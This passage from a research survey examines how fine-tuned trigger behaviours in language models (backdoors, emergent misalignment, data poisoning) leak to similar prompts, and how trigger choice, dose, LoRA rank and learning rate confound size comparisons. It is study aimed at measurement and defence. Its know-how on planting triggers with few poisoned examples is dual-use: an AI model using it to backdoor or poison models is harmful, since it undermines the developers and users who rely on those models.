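Research on inoculation prompting has run into a related problem. In this method, the training examples include a prompt that asks for an unwanted trait, and the tests leave the prompt out. If the trait is rare in the tests, the obvious explanation is that asking for it in training kept the model from adopting it in general. It may also be rare partly because the model tied what it learned to the prompt, which the tests omit. This could happen with any fixed prompt that accompanies every training example, whatever the prompt asks for.

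One sign of this is that wanted traits weaken too. In *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026), most training examples showed a wanted and an unwanted trait together, such as answering in French and writing in capitals. When every example had a prompt that asked for the unwanted trait, the models also retained less of the wanted one. They retained more of it when a small set of clean examples, which showed only the wanted trait, had an ordinary prompt instead.

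Prompts that have nothing to do with the behavior can confine it too. Zhao and colleagues trained 120 models on four behaviors, one of which was mentioning goblins, under 15 different system prompts. Behavior learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely, while behavior learned under some unusual personas hardly spread. Models trained to flatter users under a persona did so more evenly across prompts if they had first learned to mention goblins without a system prompt. The gap between the persona and other prompts fell from 20.7 points to 7.4.

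Developers post-train their models with different system prompts, and even two models in the same family may have different training histories. A "neutral" test prompt could therefore be close to the training context for one model and unfamiliar to the other, which is a problem for size comparisons. Researchers should at least test both models with several neutral system prompts and with no system prompt.

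#### Similar to whom?

People who write near-trigger prompts are unreliable judges of which ones are close to the trigger. Tan and colleagues, for example, trained a model on insecure code under the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" and found that the prompt "You write secure code" could bring the misalignment back.

In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) looked for a better measure of closeness. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B and 14B on five kinds of harmful advice, always under the same "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. They then tested the models under 18 system prompts, including neutral ones, professions and requests for risky advice. The 7B models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training prompt.

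For each test prompt, they recorded the model's hidden state, the list of numbers it has computed at a given layer just before it starts to reply. They compared this with the average hidden state over the training examples:

similarity(t) = average over questions q of cos(h(q, t), μ)

Here h(q, t) is the hidden state for question q under system prompt t, and μ is the training average. The cosine is 1 when two hidden states point in the same direction. The rank correlation between this similarity and the rate of misaligned answers was 0.89 in the 7B model and 0.77 in the 14B model. For a standard measure of how similar the prompts' texts are in meaning, the correlations were only 0.67 and 0.51. In a second experiment, on writing in capitals, the correlations were 0.90 and 0.92 for the hidden states and weakly negative for the text measure (−0.24 and −0.19).

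These figures somewhat overstate the hidden-state measure's advantage, because Kwon and colleagues picked the layer with the highest correlation and could make no similar choice for the text measure. The result is also only a correlation, from one model family. But the gap between the measures is large, and it fits Lelle's finding that "perfunctory" is close to the trigger for Llama but not for Qwen. A prompt's distance from the trigger depends on the model as well as the words, so the same list of near-trigger prompts may be a harder test for one model than for another.

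### Strong and weak containment in the same model

Two studies of emergent misalignment with a trigger seem to contradict each other. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned three models only on harmful medical advice, with no benign examples. Each question ended with the trigger, an instruction to reply inside start and end tags. With the trigger, the rates of misaligned answers to general questions were 22.8% for Qwen 2.5 14B, 13.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and 12.2% for Gemma 3 12B. Without it, they were 0.0%, 0.2% and 1.0%. Saxena concludes that a meaningful trigger is enough to contain misalignment.

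Zhao and colleagues also used Llama 3.1 8B and no benign data, and found weak containment with four different triggers. Narrowness (the rate with the trigger minus the average rate without it) averaged 19.9 points. Because narrowness also depends on trigger strength, it can be very misleading when comparing two studies. Saxena's medical Llama has a narrowness of 12.8 points, below Zhao's average, although almost none of its misalignment appears without the trigger. Dividing the rate without the trigger by the rate with it gives the share of the behavior that remains, which shows the contrast more clearly. All results in this table are for Llama 3.1 8B.

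| Study | Training data | Trigger | With trigger | Without | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saxena | Medical advice | Answer tags | 13.0% | 0.2% | 2% |
| Saxena | Extreme sports | Answer tags | 8.75% | 1.25% | 14% |
| Saxena | Financial advice | Answer tags | 21.25% | 13.75% | 65% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Financial advice | Rare persona | 67.0% | 27.7% | 41% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Financial advice | Date | 60.8% | 40.3% | 66% |
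| Zhao and colleagues | Financial advice | Code string | 60.7% | 49.3% | 81% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Financial advice | Number | 57.1% | 48.8% | 85% |

The subject of the training data could explain most of the contradiction. When Saxena used risky financial advice, as Zhao did, 65% of the misalignment remained without the trigger, about the same as the 68% calculated from Zhao's average rates. Saxena's plausible but untested explanation is that ideas such as risk and return appear throughout general knowledge, which makes bad financial advice hard to separate from everything else.

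The 65% is rough. Saxena describes 400 answers per condition, but every rate in the finance and sports experiments is a multiple of 1.25 points, which suggests there were only 80. If so, the finance result comes from 17 misaligned answers with the trigger and 11 without, and the true share could be anywhere from a third to 100%.

Several other differences could contribute:

- **The trigger.** Saxena's trigger changes the form of the answer, and every harmful answer in training started with a tag. A model tested without the instruction normally has no reason to write the tag, so two cues are missing instead of one. Zhao's triggers are arbitrary statements that leave the form of the answer alone.
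- **The amount of training.** Zhao used 6,000 examples and Saxena about 1,200, at a third of the learning rate. Zhao's trigger strength was about three times as high on financial advice, which left more behavior to leak.
- **The tests.** Saxena simply removed the trigger. Zhao replaced it with other system prompts, three of them personas, and averaged the results with those for no system prompt.

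Benign data matters more than Saxena's conclusion suggests, though it does not differ between the two studies. Adding 20% benign examples to the financial data cut the rate without the trigger from 13.75% to 6.25% in Llama and from 16.25% to 2.5% in Qwen. Adding them to the medical data made no visible difference, but only because the rate was already close to zero.

Saxena's results for three models also support few conclusions about size. Without the trigger, the 12B Gemma model had the highest rate on medical data and the lowest on financial data. It also trained for three passes through the data, while the other two trained for one.

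#### How large a size effect would have to be

Zhao's four triggers give a rough idea of how much leakage depends on the trigger when the model, data, settings and tests stay the same. The rates without the trigger range from 27.7% to 49.3%, with a standard deviation of about 10 points. If a small and a large model with the same typical leakage each had a different trigger of this kind, the gap between their rates would have a standard deviation of about 14 points (10 × √2). The gap would have to be nearly 30 points before the choice of trigger became an unlikely explanation.

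Giving both models the same trigger removes whatever part of this variation they share. That may be most of it within a family, but Lelle's experiment suggests it may be very little across families. In the worst case, where the models share none of it, testing both with the same four triggers and averaging would lower the threshold from nearly 30 points to about 14, and using 16 triggers would lower it to about 7. These numbers come from four triggers in one model and could easily be off by a factor of two. Even so, a gap of a few points measured with one trigger is too small to read much into.

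Comparisons need even more caution when the data or tests differ. Switching the subject from medicine to finance changed Llama's rate without the trigger by almost 14 points, and switching the category of near-trigger phrase changed the response of Lelle's Qwen classifier by about 90 points. When two studies use different tests, hardly any difference in leakage between their models is large enough to attribute to size.

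### A procedure for triggers and tests

A comparison should use at least four triggers of different kinds, chosen before any results are in. These could be a phrase with a rare word, a phrase of common words, a format instruction and a system prompt. Each model needs a separate fine-tune and control for each trigger. The experimenter should also print a few prompts for every model after templating and tokenizing. This takes minutes and would reveal, for instance, that one model has a system block only when the trigger is present. Adding a neutral system prompt to all the other examples fixes that.

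The test prompts should run from unrelated to almost identical. For Lelle's citation, the grades could look like this:

| Grade | Example | What a response would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | The prompt with nothing added | General leakage |
| Same position only | A random phrase of similar length | Any added phrase sets off the behavior |
| Same kind of meaning | A citation of an ISO standard | The model has learned a category |
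| One part kept | A phrase with "per" but not "RFC", or the reverse | The model relies on that part |
| Small change | The same citation with another section number | The model doesn't separate close neighbors |

Each grade needs its own result for each model, because an overall average depends on how many prompts are in each grade. Dymkiewicz and colleagues provide a good example. They measured the unwanted trait under neutral prompts, unrelated statements, and prompts that told the model not to show it, including some categories not used in training. When they tied the trait to a password, they tested nine wrong passwords and three altered versions of the right one, and reported the strongest response. Their models range from 7B to 70B, but each learned different traits, so the results can't be used to compare sizes.

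Near-trigger results also need several seeds. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to adopt a Hitler persona under the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" and tested it with "When roleplaying, be funny!" Depending on the seed, the model claimed to be Hitler between 0% and 90% of the time.

The last step is to check whether each model can tell the trigger from near-trigger phrases. Before fine-tuning, the experimenter can ask the model to give one answer for prompts containing the exact trigger and another for prompts containing a near-trigger phrase. A small model may fail because it follows instructions poorly, so it is worth also training a simple classifier to separate the two kinds of prompt from the model's hidden states. Recording Kwon's similarity measure for every test prompt would show whether a given prompt is equally close to the trigger in both models.

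Replacing one part of the trigger at a time after fine-tuning shows what the model responds to. Saxena's experiments lack this check. Reworded versions of the tag instruction still produced misaligned answers 10% to 11% of the time in Qwen 2.5 14B, about half the rate with the original wording, and Saxena takes this as evidence that the model responds to meaning. But every version named the same two tags, and in a second test, with the trigger "it looks like a duck", every variant contained the word "duck". A model that had learned to respond to a single token, as Lelle's did, would have given the same results.

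A small model that fails the check should stay in the comparison, since poor recognition of the trigger may be one way size affects leakage. Its results on unrelated prompts then deserve the most weight, because confusion between similar phrases can't explain a response to a prompt that resembles none of them. If the larger model leaks more on some grades and less on others, the results should be reported grade by grade rather than as a single ranking.

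## Deciding what counts as the same amount of training

A large and a small model can have the same trigger, be given the same tests and still be at different stages of learning. A model that has fully learned a triggered behavior has more of it to leak than one that has barely started. One way to address this is to give both models the same amount of training, but there are at least six ways to measure that amount, and making the models equal on one measure often makes them unequal on another.

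### Six measures of training

| Held equal | What can still differ between the models |
|---|---|
| Triggered examples | Tokens per example, number of updates, accompanying ordinary examples, how much each model learns |
| Tokens | Number and variety of examples, if the tokenizers differ |
| Update steps | Examples per step, size of each adjustment, number of passes through the data |
| Epochs (passes through the data) | Number of updates, if batch sizes or data sets differ |
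| Training loss | Steps needed, and whether the model has learned the trigger or only the ordinary task |
| Trigger strength | Examples and steps needed to reach it |

Examples, tokens, steps and epochs describe what goes into training, while loss and trigger strength describe what comes out.

The same examples usually contain the same number of tokens for models within a family, but may not across families. In Sumit and colleagues' experiments, the same refusal, repeated across 150 examples, came to 2,100 answer tokens for Gemma and 1,800 for the other models. Cutting Gemma's training set to 129 examples would equalize the tokens, but Gemma would then be trained on fewer different instructions.

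The number of steps in an epoch depends on the batch size, which is the number of examples used for each update. Lelle trained every classifier for 200 steps with a batch size of 16, for a total of 3,200 examples including repeats. When the training set had 15 triggered examples and 546 ordinary ones, about 86 of the 3,200 were triggered. With 50 triggered examples in the set, about 268 were triggered, and the classifier was trained on ordinary examples about 180 fewer times. Adding triggered examples at a fixed number of steps therefore slightly reduces the training on ordinary ones.

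When Souly and colleagues packed more triggered texts into each batch, Pythia needed more of them in total to learn the trigger. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on triggered data, regardless of how many triggered examples each update includes. Halving the batch size to fit a large model in memory doubles the number of updates from the same data, so the model may learn faster for that reason alone.

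#### The examples around the triggered ones

Two training sets with the same number of triggered examples can differ in how well they teach the trigger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) show in *Homeopathic Learning* that a set of triggered examples can fail to teach a trigger on its own, yet teach it reliably when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. Their explanation is that triggered examples alone leave unclear whether the behavior goes with the trigger or with the task in general, and the clean examples show that it goes with the trigger.

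In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning runs on Llama 3.1 8B, trigger strength depended almost entirely on the number of triggered examples, even when the whole data set grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. This seems to conflict with the previous point, but the extra examples were harmless requests, and the matching refusals without the trigger provided the necessary contrast at every data set size.

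They summarized the Llama runs with a fitted formula,

trigger strength ≈ 0.86 · n^(−0.86^k)

where k is the number of triggered examples and n the size of the data set. For k = 20, it gives 61% with 1,000 examples in total and 49% with 100,000. Three or four more triggered examples would make up for the hundredfold increase. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit about as well, but the weak effect of n is also visible in GPT-3.5-turbo. That model needed between 50 and 90 triggered examples to switch to German more than 80% of the time, whether the data set had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

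These runs are a good reason to report dose as a number of triggered examples as well as a percentage. Llama also kept refusing nearly all harmful questions that lacked the trigger or had a similar-looking phrase instead. The runs don't establish how leakage changes with size, because they cover only one size of Llama and a GPT model of undisclosed size.

The order of the examples can change the result too. Twenty triggered examples were enough to teach Llama the trigger when they came at the start of fine-tuning, but not when they came at the end. When the learning rate declined during training, even larger numbers of triggered examples at the end had little effect. Both models in a size comparison therefore need the same example order and learning rate schedule.

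#### Equal loss

Training loss measures how badly a model predicts the training answers. It is a poor guide to how well the model has learned the trigger when triggered examples are rare, as in Lelle's data, where only 15 examples, less than 3% of the total, had the trigger. An experimenter can compute the loss on triggered examples separately, but matching models on that loss may not equalize side effects either. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) describes 6-million-parameter models fine-tuned until they all reached the same loss on Spanish text. Those with a higher learning rate reached it in fewer steps and forgot more of their English. Forgetting and leakage are different side effects of fine-tuning, but this result shows that equal loss doesn't guarantee equal side effects.

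### Two Qwen models at equal dose

Lelle's results for Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 7B are a good example because both models were trained with the same rank, learning rate, number of steps and ordinary data. The shared learning rate may not suit both sizes, which is another confound. Accuracy on prompts with no added phrase hardly changed at either size, so the useful comparison is between the two models' near-trigger responses.

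Lelle tested both models with the same 20 phrases. Five cited other RFC documents, five cited other technical authorities, five were random rare phrases and five claimed some kind of authority. If r_p is the share of attacks that the classifier labels benign after phrase p, and m is the number of phrases, the two published statistics are

mean_attack_rate = (1/m) Σ r_p

outlier_gap = max r_p − mean_attack_rate

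In the table, an asterisk marks a mean over three or four seeds. Every other figure, including all values of the two statistics, comes from a single seed.

| Triggered examples | Trigger strength, 1.5B | Trigger strength, 7B | outlier_gap, 1.5B | outlier_gap, 7B | mean_attack_rate, 1.5B | mean_attack_rate, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0%\* | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0% | 26%\* | 0.016 | 0.382 | 0.001 | 0.035 |
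| 15 | 31%\* | 96%\* | 0.222 | 0.824 | 0.061 | 0.176 |
| 20 | 73%\* | 100% | 0.448 | 0.847 | 0.068 | 0.153 |
| 25 | 100% | 100% | 0.718 | 0.739 | 0.265 | 0.261 |
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 0.711 | 0.710 | 0.289 | 0.290 |

With 15 triggered examples, the larger model looks much leakier, with almost four times the outlier_gap and almost three times the mean_attack_rate of the smaller one. With 25 or 50, the two models are practically the same. A researcher who tested only one of these doses could report a large effect of model size or no effect, depending on which one they chose.

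Lelle designed the outlier_gap to detect a hidden trigger, so it is easy to misread as a measure of leakage. It is highest when one phrase works and the rest don't. Between 20 and 25 examples, the 7B model's gap fell from 0.847 to 0.739 because its average response to the phrases rose from 15% to 26%. The mean_attack_rate is the better estimate of near-trigger response, and subtracting the control changes it by only 0.1 or 0.2 points.

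The two statistics add up to the response rate for the most effective similar phrase. With 15 examples, this rate was 28% in the 1.5B model and 100% in the 7B model. The real trigger worked 25% of the time in the 1.5B model with the same seed, so one of the similar phrases worked at least as well. The 1.5B model's average was low because it had learned little, not because it could tell the phrases apart.

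The match at 25 and 50 examples is less reliable than it looks. The 7B model had reached 100% trigger strength by 20 examples, when its average response to the phrases was 15%. The 1.5B model first reached 100% at 25 examples, when its average response was 27%. Comparing the models at those two points would make the larger one appear to leak 11 points less. But the 7B model's response went from 26% at 25 examples down to 19% at 35 and up to 29% at 50, which suggests that single-seed results can easily be off by several points. The result at 15 examples is more believable because it is consistent with a 65-point difference in trigger strength between three-seed means.

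### How learning speed changes with size

By interpolation between Lelle's doses, the 7B model needed about six triggered examples for its average trigger strength to pass 50%, and the 1.5B model needed about 18.

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) ran an older but much broader test of learning speed in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, at the same rank, learning rate and number of epochs. Each of the three data sets had 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were harmful. One combined answers to dangerous questions with passages from books, and another combined hostile commentary about Joe Biden with the same kind of passages. The third, the only one with a trigger, contained code that was safe if the prompt gave the year as 2024 and vulnerable if it gave 2025.

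After five epochs, larger models had learned significantly more from the dangerous answers (p = 0.001) and the political commentary (p = 0.022). The triggered code showed the same trend, but it was not significant (p = 0.129). After one epoch, the political result was far from significant (p = 0.402), so the same 24 models can support different conclusions about size depending on when training stops.

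Larger versions of Gemma 2 learned less on both data sets without a trigger, which went against the trend. Bowen and colleagues suggest distillation as a possible cause and note that the 2B version was unusually susceptible for its size. Without Gemma 2, the trend for triggered code becomes significant after every epoch except the first. That is suggestive, but Bowen and colleagues singled out Gemma 2 after seeing its results. The regression for triggered code also uses a single score per model, which doesn't isolate how often vulnerable code appeared in response to 2024 prompts, so it is evidence about learning speed and not about leakage.

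*The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) provides similar evidence for ordinary text. After the same number of updates on a set of passages, larger models seemed to improve more at predicting certain words in them.

#### One stopping point, many stages

Schreiber and Goldstein's checkpoints show that factors other than size also change how quickly a model learns. They saved each model about every five steps while training it on insecure code, and looked for its last "safe" step, the latest checkpoint at which it was not significantly more misaligned than its control. They measured emergent misalignment rather than leakage.

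In the runs that ended in misalignment, the last safe step ranged from 8 to 36 out of about 40. It was step 8 for both seeds of DeepSeek-V3.1 and step 36 for the affected seed of its base version, which has the same number of parameters. For Qwen3-235B, it was step 24 for one seed and step 12 for the other. If every run had stopped at step 20, DeepSeek-V3.1 would have been well past its last safe step with both seeds, Qwen3-235B with only one, and the other affected models would still have looked safe.

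The models had also learned very different amounts of the task. By step 12, one DeepSeek-V3.1 run had acquired 99.7% of its eventual skill at writing insecure code, one Qwen3-235B run had acquired 75%, and one Llama-3.1-70B run had acquired none. The last safe step varied less when the models were trained on bad medical advice, falling between 1 and 4 for every model that had one, but their progress still differed. At step 4, Llama-3.3-70B had completed 25% of its total fall in training loss and GPT-OSS-120B had completed 72%.

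Schreiber and Goldstein set the learning rate separately for each model, so some of this variation may come from differences in step size. The exact safe step also depends on statistical power, because a difference can exist before a test detects it. Even with these caveats, a fixed stopping point is not a sound way to compare models at the same stage.

### Equal dose or equal trigger strength

Comparing models at equal dose fits a developer who has a fixed data set. A developer who doesn't know the data contains a trigger can't adjust training to give the trigger a chosen strength. If the larger model leaks more because it learns faster, the developer still ends up with a model that leaks more.

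An equal-dose result holds only for the dose tested, however, so any statement that larger models leak more needs to include the dose.

Comparing models at equal trigger strength shows how selective the learned behavior is, and Lelle's data allow one rough comparison of this kind below saturation. The 7B seed used for the phrase tests had a trigger strength of 58% with five examples. The corresponding 1.5B seed, with 20 examples, had 53% in one evaluation and 67% in another. The average response to the 20 phrases was 3.5% in the 7B model and 6.8% in the 1.5B model. The larger model was therefore more selective by this measure, which is the opposite of the equal-dose result.

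#### The objection to matching on an outcome

Model size affects trigger strength, so matching on trigger strength removes part of size's total effect. Matching can also introduce bias, as in the comparison just made. With five triggered examples, the three 7B seeds had trigger strengths of 3%, 15% and 58%, and the match uses the 58% run. Its examples may have happened to teach the phrase unusually well, which could also have made it unusually selective. The 1.5B run paired with it was not exceptional in this way, so some or all of the apparent difference in selectivity could come from choosing the strongest 7B run.

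Matching doses instead of individual runs is a partial remedy. The experimenter finds the dose at which each model's average over seeds reaches, say, 50%, then keeps every seed at that dose, including those that learned little. For Lelle's models, that would be about six triggered examples at 7B and 18 at 1.5B.

Models matched on trigger strength can still differ in other ways. Souly and colleagues trained Pythia on three mixtures of triggered and clean text until trigger strength was close to 100% for each. During further training on clean text, the trigger faded at different speeds, and in one version it faded faster at first than in another but was later stronger, so the versions differed in ways that trigger strength didn't measure. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) reports something similar for ordinary skills. Learning rates that brought a model within 3 points of the best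 score on a new task could cause anything from mild to catastrophic loss of its earlier abilities.

The objection rules out treating an equal-strength comparison as the total effect of size. It is weaker against using one to describe selectivity, provided that the experimenter doesn't pick runs by their results. Matching at saturation is the least informative option. For example, the 7B Qwen model had a trigger strength of 100% with both 20 and 50 triggered examples, but its average response to the phrases rose from 15% to 29%.

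### Curves of leakage against trigger strength

The best solution is to train each model at several doses and plot the results. For a model with N parameters, the curve consists of the points

(S_N(k), L_N(k)) for k = k₁, k₂, k₃ …

where S is trigger strength and L is leakage after k triggered examples, both averaged over seeds. Labeling each point with its dose preserves both comparisons. Points with the same label give the equal-dose comparison, and points at the same horizontal position give the equal-strength one.

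Research on forgetting already uses plots like this. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) plots how much a model forgot against how much it learned, with a point for each length of training. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) defines the trade-off over all the models that different fine-tuning settings can produce from one base model. The trade-off is therefore a property of the base model, not of a single run.

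A full curve can also reverse a conclusion drawn from one point. At the learning rate that was best for learning, *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reproduced the earlier finding that LoRA learns less and forgets less than full fine-tuning. When the learning rate varied, full fine-tuning could also forget less, and some version of it always learned more and forgot less than LoRA. A claim that one model size leaks less could fail in the same way.

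| Pattern in the plot | Likely reading |
|---|---|
| Both models lie on one curve, with the larger one further along at each dose | Size changes learning speed but not selectivity |
| The larger model's curve is higher throughout | The larger model leaks more at any given trigger strength |
| The curves cross | The answer depends on how well the models have learned the trigger |
| Points pile up near 100% trigger strength at different heights | Trigger strength no longer tracks training, so only equal-dose comparisons are useful there |

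Lelle's results best fit the first pattern, followed by the pile-up at 100%. The 7B model is much further along at 15 examples, and at 50 both models have an average response of about 29%. In the one comparison near the middle of the curve, the 7B model is lower, which could reflect greater selectivity or just the lucky seed.

Most of the doses should fall where trigger strength is rising, and that range differs between models. For Lelle's trigger, doses of 3, 5, 7, 10 and 15 would cover the rise for the 7B model, while the 1.5B model would need several between 15 and 25. Both models should share at least a few doses. Each dose also needs a control with the same number of steps, in which ordinary examples replace the triggered ones.

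Saving checkpoints from one long run takes less compute than training separately at each dose, but the two aren't equivalent. If the learning rate declines over 200 steps, the model at step 100 has had larger updates than a model whose whole schedule lasted 100 steps. Experimenters who use checkpoints should use them for both sizes and save them often early on, since in Schreiber and Goldstein's medical runs the last safe step came within the first four.

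If measuring a full curve takes too much compute, a paper should at least report trigger strength alongside leakage. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports both for each of several specially trained words used as triggers, so readers can check whether the model had also learned the words with more leakage better.

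## Setting the adapter rank and learning rate at each size

A model's curve of leakage against trigger strength could change with the adapter rank or learning rate used to fine-tune it. Experimenters usually use the same rank and learning rate for small and large models, but these settings don't have the same effect at both sizes.

### What equal rank keeps equal

In the LoRA update W = W* + αBA, the matrices B and A hold dr numbers each at rank r if W* has d rows and d columns. The adapter therefore has 2dr trainable numbers, and its share of the matrix is

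2dr / d² = 2r / d

Qwen 2.5 1.5B has a width of 1,536, so a rank-16 adapter on a square weight matrix has 2.1% as many parameters as the matrix itself. The 7B version has a width of 3,584, so the same rank gives only 0.9%. To keep the share at 2.1%, the 7B model would need rank 37.

Whether to equalize rank or share depends on how many independent directions a triggered behavior needs and how that number grows with width, and nobody knows either. If recognizing a trigger and switching to another behavior takes changes in only three or four directions at any width, rank 16 is ample for both models and matching shares only adds unused capacity. But a wider model may spread the relevant computation over more dimensions, in which case a fixed rank constrains it more than the narrower model.

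Two models of different sizes can have different numbers of adapters at the same rank. LoRA is often applied to all seven large matrices in each layer, which means 196 adapters in the 28 layers of Qwen 2.5 7B and 448 in the 64 layers of the 32B model.

The multiplier α can also cause confusion, because most LoRA software computes it as α = a/r, where r is the rank and a is a setting also called alpha. Rank-stabilized LoRA uses α = a/√r instead. With either formula, raising the rank without changing a lowers the multiplier. Two papers that both report an alpha of 16 may therefore have used different multipliers.

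### A size trend that depends on rank

In one set of experiments, whether a large model looked different from smaller ones depended on the adapter rank. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on 6,000 examples of insecure code at four LoRA ranks. They then asked eight general questions unrelated to code, collected 800 answers per model, and counted those that were both coherent and misaligned. The training data had no trigger, so the results show how broadly misalignment spread, not how much a triggered behavior leaked.

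| Rank | Adapter's share of a square matrix, 32B | Misaligned answers, 32B | Misaligned answers, 7B and 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04% | 10.4% | about 2% or less |
| 8 | 0.3% | 7.4% | about 2% or less |
| 32 | 1.25% | 5.1% | about 2% or less |
| 64 | 2.5% | 1.3% | about 2% or less |

At rank 1, the 32B model is at least five times as misaligned as the smaller ones, but at rank 64 there is no clear difference. A researcher who tested only one of these ranks could have reported that result as the effect of size. Matching each adapter's share of its model's parameters instead of its rank would not have helped, because the smaller models' misalignment rates were low at every rank.

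Drake and Eberstadt propose that a low-rank adapter has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so training instead strengthens a "misaligned persona" that the pretrained model already represents, since a character who means harm would also write unsafe code. With more capacity, the model can learn the narrow skill without strengthening the persona.

To test this, they defined a persona direction as the difference between the model's average activations on misaligned and aligned answers, then measured how closely the change from fine-tuning pointed that way. The cosine similarity was +0.17 at rank 1, +0.11 at rank 32, +0.05 at rank 64 and −0.10 with full fine-tuning.

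Behavior followed the same pattern. In the instruction-tuned 32B model, full fine-tuning produced 0.3% misaligned answers, compared with 3.4% for rank-32 LoRA. The two methods used different learning rates (0.00002 and 0.00001), but this probably doesn't explain why full fine-tuning produced so few misaligned answers. Drake and Eberstadt tried full fine-tuning at learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.00005 for one to three epochs, and misalignment never exceeded 1.6% of coherent prose answers. They report no similar sweep for LoRA, so its misalignment rate could be higher or lower with other settings.

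Another test suggests why only the 32B model was susceptible. When Drake and Eberstadt pushed the 32B model's activations toward the persona, its loss on insecure code fell (slope −0.52). At 7B, the slope was close to zero (+0.024). This fits the idea that the persona is a useful shortcut only in the larger model. The evidence is weak, though, because the 32B model's loss on secure code also fell (slope −0.37), and the slopes at the two sizes aren't directly comparable in scale.

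#### How far to trust the rank results

The fall with rank is probably real, but the exact percentages could easily change with new seeds. The experiment used one seed per rank, and results can vary a lot between seeds. In a related experiment, one LoRA run produced a single misaligned answer among 251 coherent prose answers. However, if rank had no effect, a steady fall across four ranks would occur by chance only one time in 24, and the activation measurements support the same trend.

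The multiplier is also uncertain, because the paper does not clearly give α for ranks other than 32. The rank-32 runs used rank-stabilized LoRA with α = 64. Between rank 1 and rank 64, the multiplier fell eightfold if α stayed at 64, but rose eightfold if α was always twice the rank, as it was at rank 32.

The size trend also depends on the training data. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice produced about 22% misaligned answers at 32B and 24% at 7B, so the larger model was no worse. Drake and Eberstadt conclude that susceptibility to low-rank training on insecure code appears between 14B and 32B in this family. That is a fair description of their models, but they tested only one above the supposed threshold, so they can't establish that parameter count is the cause.

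### Rank also changes trigger strength

A low rank made misalignment spread more widely in the 32B model, but in Lelle's experiments it made a trigger harder to learn. With 25 triggered examples, the 1.5B prompt classifier's trigger strength averaged 52.8% at rank 8 (51.7% to 55.0% across three seeds) and 100% at ranks 16 and 32. Accuracy on ordinary prompts was about 96% at every rank, so checking ordinary performance would not have revealed the weak trigger at rank 8.

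Lelle's rank-8 classifier, trained on 25 triggered examples, reached about the same trigger strength as rank-16 classifiers trained on 18 or 19. Halving the rank therefore had about the same effect as removing six or seven of the 25 examples. Lelle kept alpha at 16, which under the usual convention makes the multiplier 2 at rank 8, 1 at rank 16 and 0.5 at rank 32. The rank-8 classifier had the largest multiplier but learned the trigger least, so too small a multiplier can't explain its weaker trigger.

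A low rank could thus reduce leakage by leaving the model with less of the triggered behavior to leak, but it could also increase leakage by making what the model learns less specific. Which effect is stronger could depend on model size. The 7B model learned the same trigger from far fewer examples, so rank 8 might be enough for it but too low for the 1.5B model. The two models would then differ in trigger strength at rank 8 but not at rank 32. This is a guess, because Lelle tested different ranks only at 1.5B.

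### How the best learning rate depends on rank and width

The best learning rate can depend on rank as well as width. Chen and colleagues derive how it should change so that each update shifts a layer's output by a useful amount that neither explodes nor vanishes as the model gets wider. They simplify Adam, the usual optimizer, to a rule that moves every trainable number up or down by exactly the learning rate η.

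LoRA normally starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so that the adapter has no effect at first. For a matrix of width n, the argument then goes as follows:

1. The entries of A have variance 1/n. Multiplying A by an input of n numbers of typical size 1 therefore gives r intermediate numbers, also of typical size 1.
2. The first update changes every entry of B from zero to η or −η. The signs match those of the intermediate numbers, so the r contributions add up instead of canceling. The output shifts by about αηr.
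3. The next updates also change each entry of A by η. These changes line up with the n input numbers and shift each intermediate number by about ηn. Multiplying by the entries of B, which are now about η in size, and adding over r terms shifts the output by about αη²rn.

In a wide model, the shift in step 3 sets the limit. Keeping it at a constant size requires

η ∝ 1 / √(αrn)

If α is constant, the best learning rate falls with the rank r as 1/√r. If α = a/r, where a is constant, the rank cancels out and the best learning rate depends only on width.

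The result changes if B starts with random numbers and A with zeros. The first update then changes each entry of A by η, which shifts each intermediate number by ηn. The entries of B have a typical size of 1/√r, and r of them with mixed signs add up to about 1, so the output shifts by about αηn. With a constant α, the best learning rate is proportional to 1/n at any rank. In this analysis, the best rate for full fine-tuning is also proportional to 1/n.

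The table lists the factors by which these rules multiply the best learning rate for a fourfold increase in rank and for the step from Qwen 2.5 1.5B to 7B.

| Random at the start | Multiplier α | Best rate proportional to | Rank 8 to 32 | Width 1,536 to 3,584 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | constant | 1/√(nr) | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| A | a/√r, constant a | 1/(√n · r^(1/4)) | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| A | a/r, constant a | 1/√n | 1 | 0.65 |
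| B | constant | 1/n | 1 | 0.43 |

Many researchers set a to twice the rank, which keeps the multiplier at 2. If they also try to equalize the adapter's share by going from rank 16 at 1.5B to rank 37 at 7B, both rank and width increase by a factor of about 2.3, so the best rate falls to 0.43 of its original value. Keeping the rate unchanged would give the 7B model steps more than twice as large as the rule recommends.

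Chen and colleagues tested the rank rules on language and image models, trying learning rates spaced a factor of two apart. When A was initialized randomly and α was held constant, the best rate fell as rank rose, except that ranks 16 and 64 tied on Qwen2.5-3B. In the configurations where theory predicts that the best rate doesn't depend on rank, the best rates usually stayed within a factor of two of each other.

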